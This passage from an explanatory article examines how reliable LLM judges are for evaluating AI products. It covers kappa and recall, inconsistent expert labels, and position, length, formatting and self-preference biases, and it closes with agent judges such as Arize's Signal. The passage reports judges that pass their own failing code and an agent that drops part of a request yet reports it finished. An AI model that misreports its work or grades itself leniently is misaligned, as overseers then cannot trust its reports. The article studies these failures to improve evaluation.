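At Honeycomb, Husain could rely on the plain rate of agreement because about half of the queries in the test were failures. He advises against using it when one label is much more common than the other. In the live example above, GPT-4 agrees with the experts on 923 of the 1,000 answers, or 92%, even though it is wrong about four in ten of the answers it flags. A judge that passed everything would agree with the experts 90% of the time.

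Arize's *Evaluators*, a short guide for Phoenix users, recommends that teams aim for more than 80% agreement with people before using a judge in production. The judge that passes everything would meet that target, but the guide's sample code also prints precision and recall, which would reveal the problem.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

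Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the answers. In the example it is about 80%, which gives GPT-4 a kappa of 0.61. The judge that passes everything gets 0. Husain and Shankar recommend kappa for comparing human annotators. For judges they prefer two rates, recall and the share of good outputs that the judge correctly passes, because a single figure can't show which kind of mistake the judge is making.

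### When the human labels are unreliable

All of these measures count the expert's labels as correct. When Carter read the judge's critiques at Honeycomb, he realised he "wasn't being consistent" about some edge cases. Experts also change their standards as they read. Husain and Shankar call this criteria drift, and give the example of a support agent that follows the company's refund policy. A reviewer might notice how frustrating the process is for customers only after reading several conversations. The team then has to revisit the labels the reviewer made under the old standard.

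If several people label the same cases, Husain and Shankar advise them to work independently, discuss the differences, write a rule that settles each one, and relabel the affected cases. For most small and medium-sized companies, they prefer a single expert with the final say. This avoids long arguments but leaves nobody to catch the expert's mistakes.

Those mistakes have a large effect when faults are rare. Suppose an expert gets 5% of labels wrong in each direction. Among 1,000 answers, 100 of them faulty, the expert correctly marks 95 of the faulty answers but also marks 45 good ones as faulty. A perfect judge flags only the 100 faulty answers, so its recall measured against the expert's labels is 95 out of 140, or 68%.

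Arize compared human and LLM labels while building the LibreEval dataset. It hired annotators through a labelling company and first showed them the majority verdict of three LLM judges. The annotators agreed with it on 96 of 100 answers. Agreement fell to 81 on another 100 answers when the verdict was hidden. Some of the earlier agreement probably came from people accepting the verdict they were shown. A team that wants independent labels should therefore hide the judge's verdict until the expert has decided.

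Arize's researchers then reviewed the second hundred themselves and found the LLM panel right on 92 and the annotators on 85. They concluded that the panel was the more reliable labeller. But with only two possible labels, the panel must have been right in 13 of the 19 disagreements and the annotators in 6. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six. The annotators were also outside contractors, and the documents covered subjects such as medicine and law. Husain and Shankar warn against outsourcing this work because people without the relevant knowledge tend to label superficially.

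Arize used the panel's majority vote as the correct answer for the whole dataset. When it later scored models against those labels, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but both had been on the panel. The researchers point out that the two models had also written some of the questions and answers, which may have given them another advantage.

### Ready-made judges and harder cases

Husain and Shankar answer "No" when asked whether teams should use ready-made metrics. They argue on hamel.dev that scores for qualities such as helpfulness or coherence may have nothing to do with how a particular product fails, and that good scores create false confidence. They accept that experienced practitioners can use such metrics to find traces worth reading. They sell a course on building custom evals, so they have a commercial interest too.

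Yan tested how well a natural language inference model, a small model that decides whether one text follows from another, could spot summaries that contradict their source. He measured this with ROC-AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The off-the-shelf model scored 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. After further training on human-labelled examples, it scored 0.85. Some of those examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so the gain might be smaller on a company's own data.

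Arize's advice is closer to this objection than its 85% figure might suggest. In the instructions for the faithfulness evaluator, Arize "highly" recommends adapting the prompt to the user's own case, and in its short guide it limits the pre-built evaluators to exploration until a team has validated them. But a team that adapts the prompt can no longer rely on the published F1, which applied to the original wording. The benchmark is evidence that a template is a sensible place to start, but the team still has to test its own version.

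Husain (2025), in *Selecting The Right AI Evals Tool*, reports that a panel of three specialists, himself included, had a generally positive view of Phoenix, so the objection isn't a rejection of the tool either. They liked being able to run it on their own machines and control the process from a notebook. Husain was much more wary of features in which an AI writes the grading criteria and immediately applies them, with no person checking either step.

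Ready-made judges make most sense for failures that many products share. Any assistant that answers from documents can invent a claim, whereas what counts as "helpful" differs between a pharmacy and a games shop. Yet even invented claims can be hard to detect. Bao and colleagues built *FaithBench* (2024) from summaries by ten language models, in which people had marked the hallucinations. Automatic detectors were only about 50% accurate, no better than chance.

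Bao and colleagues deliberately chose articles on which detectors often disagreed. When two detectors give opposite verdicts, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such cases has to be 50%, however accurate they are elsewhere. The result therefore shows how detectors perform on disputed cases, not ordinary ones, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

A later method, FaithJudge, did better on the same benchmark by giving an LLM judge examples of hallucinations that people had annotated. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on hallucinated summaries) was 84% with o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents fetched by a search. The judge still tended to miss hallucinations. With a much smaller model,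 Qwen 2.5 7B, balanced accuracy was 72%, so the choice of judge mattered a good deal even with annotated examples.

Some of the remaining errors may be disputes about what counts as a hallucination. FaithBench's annotators used separate categories for statements that aren't in the article but are supported by general knowledge ("benign") and for cases they couldn't settle ("questionable"). If an article mentions Paris and the summary adds that it is the capital of France, the summary is unfaithful under the definition in Phoenix's faithfulness evaluator, because the added fact isn't in the source. Phoenix's new hallucination evaluator allows ordinary general knowledge, so it should accept the addition. A team has to decide which rule its product needs before it can say that either judge is wrong.

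## Judge biases and the failures that fixed rubrics miss

A consistent judge can still be biased, and switching from scores to labels won't fix this, since a judge can repeat a wrong label as easily as a wrong number. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found two clear examples. When Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, compared pairs of answers, it almost always repeated its earlier verdicts (its test-retest reliability was 0.992 out of 1). Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first answer about half the time, but Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from that. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as consistent, and its rate was 12.5 points away.

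### The order of two answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and found that GPT-4's preferences between answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also described the biases that researchers still measure.

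"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, asking a judge which answer was better, and then asking again with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, and in 75% it favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the two answers were sometimes so similar that even people couldn't tell them apart.

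The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Anything else counts as a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls. It cancels the effect of position, but it can also discard a lot of information, because a tie hides any real difference in quality between the answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older families of open models and found that 55% of comparisons changed winner after the swap, compared with the 50% expected from a judge choosing at random.

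Newer judges vary widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues tested judges on pairs of different answers and found biases ranging from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible in all five judges tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it used pairs of identical answers. That test would have missed Claude-v1's strong bias, because the judges in the 2023 study always declared a tie when the answers were identical.

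The task matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off in that study. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, Haiku's verdict changed with the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. A team that compares answers in pairs should test both orders on its own data.

### Bias in single labels

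*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, by Yan, reviews about two dozen papers, the latest from July 2024. Yan recommends grading one answer at a time for objective questions, such as whether an answer is faithful to its source. Pairwise comparison is more reliable for subjective qualities such as tone. Where possible, Yan has judges return binary outputs, which make it easy to calculate precision and recall.

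Of the three biases that Zheng and colleagues described, only position bias is specific to pairwise comparison, because a judge that sees one answer can't favour the first of two. But a judge scoring a single answer can show a related bias, favouring a score because of its place in the list of options. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues gave six open judges a five-point scale and rotated the options so that every score appeared equally often in every place. An unbiased judge would have picked each place 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias.

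The bias persisted with only two options. For five of the six judges it was weakest with three or five, so binary labels offer no special protection against it. A team can shuffle the options and combine several verdicts. Among the judges that benefited, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave. But shuffling brought verdicts closer to human ratings mainly when the judge was strongly biased to begin with.

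Examples in the prompt can also bias a judge's labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a yes/no judge that graded the same answers with different mixes of examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers, which raised the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points. An equal surplus of rejections had no such effect. Husain's method puts an expert's critiques into the prompt, so if most of them are of passing answers, the product may look better than it is. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, though the judge still made mistakes on individual answers.

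Some judges are lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessed feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by high school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If half of a product's outputs were bad, a judge with those rates would still pass about 86% of all outputs. Yan reports a similar pattern in an older study, where GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised over 95% of summaries consistent with their source but only 30–60% of inconsistent ones.

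A team can use a small set of human labels to estimate how lenient its judge is and correct the overall pass rate. In *Beyond Consensus*, this correction reduced the largest error in the estimated rate to 1.2%. However, it doesn't identify which of the passed outputs are bad.

### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

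Two studies from 2026 included the same five newer judges but reached different conclusions. Norman and colleagues took ordinary pairs of answers and correlated the difference in length with the verdict. Soumik expanded 50 answers to almost three times their length without changing the content, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the longer version always won. Soumik tested formatting the same way, comparing plain prose with identical content in markdown, with headings, bold type and bullet points.

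| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer version (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The difference probably comes from the tests. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for certain presentation from quality. Soumik's pairs hold the content constant, so they measure the bias more directly. But there are only 50 pairs, and the result for Claude Sonnet 4 is a net difference of six verdicts.

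Norman and colleagues recommend giving length bias less prominence in standard pairwise tests. That seems premature for a team whose new prompt makes answers longer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* also reports strong length bias in cheap judges and none in frontier ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Soumik classes as a frontier model, scored +0.40.

In absolute terms, formatting affected four of the five judges more than length did, and it affected Llama almost as much. Readers might find markdown easier to follow, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. A team should give both answers the same formatting before judging, unless formatting is part of what it wants to test.

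These experiments all compared pairs of responses, so they don't show how often length changes a pass/fail label. Yan's review describes a study in which GPT-4 graded single pieces of feedback from 1 to 7. It gave one model an average of 4.7, while people gave the same model 2.9, and it favoured responses with more examples. A team can test its own judge by padding answers that failed and counting how many now pass.

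### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own text or a related model's. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers won 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1, the difference was 25%. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers left open whether models are biased towards their own answers.

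This bias is hard to measure because a model that scores its own answers highly may have written better ones. Awuni and colleagues therefore had different judges score the same answers. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available credit, while judges from the other three families gave them 54.4%. The quality of the answers can't explain that 7.6-point gap, since it was the same for every judge. Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

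Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for much of this self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than its rival and replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one. This comparison accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in their reproductions of four earlier studies. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise concludes that most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems, with the cause of the rest still in dispute.

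The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A judge from another model family helps with favouritism, but it won't help much if it can't solve the problem either. In that case, a reference answer might help. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reference solution, it accepted wrong answers to maths questions 3 times out of 20, down from 14.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested for self-preference bias in yes/no verdicts on single answers. A program could check each criterion, such as whether a text contained commas or code passed a test, so the correct verdicts were known. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. However, it judged 97% of the code checks correctly, so such mistakes were rare. On the instruction-following test, only two judges showed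 a statistically significant bias.

Pombal and colleagues then compared code of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so hard problems don't seem to explain all of its self-preference. Self-preference was much weaker in yes/no verdicts than in pairwise comparison, but about as strong as in numeric scoring. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

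### Alyx and the case for agent judges

All of these remedies depend on the team already knowing what to ask. In *The Future of Evals*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Dhinakaran (2026) described a case where Arize didn't know. Its own assistant, Alyx, had gained a longer memory, the ability to build new interfaces for users, and access to an enormous number of traces. It also began to forget context, fail to recognise when a task was finished, and get stuck in loops. Arize's LLM judges used fixed rubrics (written lists of criteria) and didn't catch all of these failures.

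Dhinakaran proposed adding a third method, agent judges, which can explore a trace without a fixed path. She thinks most teams already use the first two methods below and will eventually need all three.

| Method | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code check | Behaviour with an exact rule | A tool call lacks a required field |
| LLM judge | Faults in a response that the team can describe in advance | A reply contains an invented claim |
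| Agent judge | Faults in the path the assistant took, or in the harness, the software that manages its tools, memory and permissions | The assistant drops part of a request and reports that it has finished |

Dhinakaran said that an agent could find problems that a conventional judge "just would never be able to", and gave repeated calls to the same tool as an example. But a few lines of code can count identical calls and flag the fifth. An LLM judge that receives the whole conversation can also detect whether the assistant forgot something, if someone has thought to ask it. The better argument for an agent judge is that it may find a failure before anyone has written a check for it. Once the team knows about the failure, it can often use a cheaper check to detect it.

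Arize's product for this is Signal, a long-running agent that reads traces as they arrive. According to AI Engineer, it groups emerging problems into investigations. Other agents with access to the application's code then gather context and propose repairs, which engineers review. In the talk, Dhinakaran said that Signal had found loops and inefficient sequences of steps that her team wouldn't have thought to look for, and that it could submit code fixes. She was launching the product and gave no figures for its precision, recall or agreement with people.

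### How well agent judges do

Independent studies of other agent judges are encouraging. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human experts on 96.4% of 1,152 verdicts about financial spreadsheets made by AI agents. However, it got 11.1% of the verdicts in the less common class wrong, compared with 1.8% of the rest. The published rates imply that the less common class made up about a fifth of the verdicts. The verdicts also came from only 12 spreadsheet attempts, so the sample is narrower than it looks.

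*SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports similar accuracy for GPT-5.5 running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 941 decisions about another agent's work, it agreed with human judgments 96% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other almost as often as either disagreed with the human judgments.

But both judges had a rubric, so these results show that an agent can apply written criteria to complicated work. Finding problems nobody has listed, as Signal is supposed to do, is harder. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) comes closer to testing that. People and agent judges talked to the same model and rated it from 0 to 1. The agents' ratings differed from people's by 0.188 on average, slightly less than people's ratings differed from each other (0.201). When the participants read the agents' notes, 41% said the AI had found issues they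 had missed, and 19% said the reverse. This is some evidence that agents can discover new problems, but it rests on people's impressions and doesn't show how many of the reported issues were real.

An ordinary LLM judge can also do well on agents' work if someone tells it what to look for. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 grading notes that listed each task's subgoals, ran it several times and took the majority verdict. Its kappa with a human rater was between 0.84 and 0.92. The study counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which inflates the kappa, and its tasks differed from those in the agent-judge studies. Still, a team that can write such notes should try this before paying for an agent judge.

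There is less evidence on cost. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) found that an agent judge ranked articles in the same order as a study with 53 human reviewers, at a fraction of the cost. But agreement was only moderate, and the researchers based their claims about quality on the human study alone. The saving was also relative to human reviewers, whereas most teams would be replacing or supplementing an LLM judge. Soumik's most accurate set-up, which used two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost about $0.001 per verdict, or $1,000 for a million traces. An agent that made 40 calls of the same size would cost about $20,000 for a million traces, and probably more if it had to reread a long trace at each step.

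Agent judges can also take a lot of human work to set up. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web, researchers validated and refined each judge in two stages, then had another person check the judges on 15 tasks. A team could limit both problems by running an agent judge on a sample of traces and turning what it finds into code checks or Eval templates.

Self-preference can also bias the evaluation of Signal's proposed repairs. If the same model family writes a repair and judges whether it worked, the judge may be too lenient, as GPT-5 was with its own failing code. Arize's process tests repairs on the whole application to see whether they help or cause new faults elsewhere, and an engineer has to approve the change. Those tests are more convincing if code checks or a judge from another model family are used to score the results.
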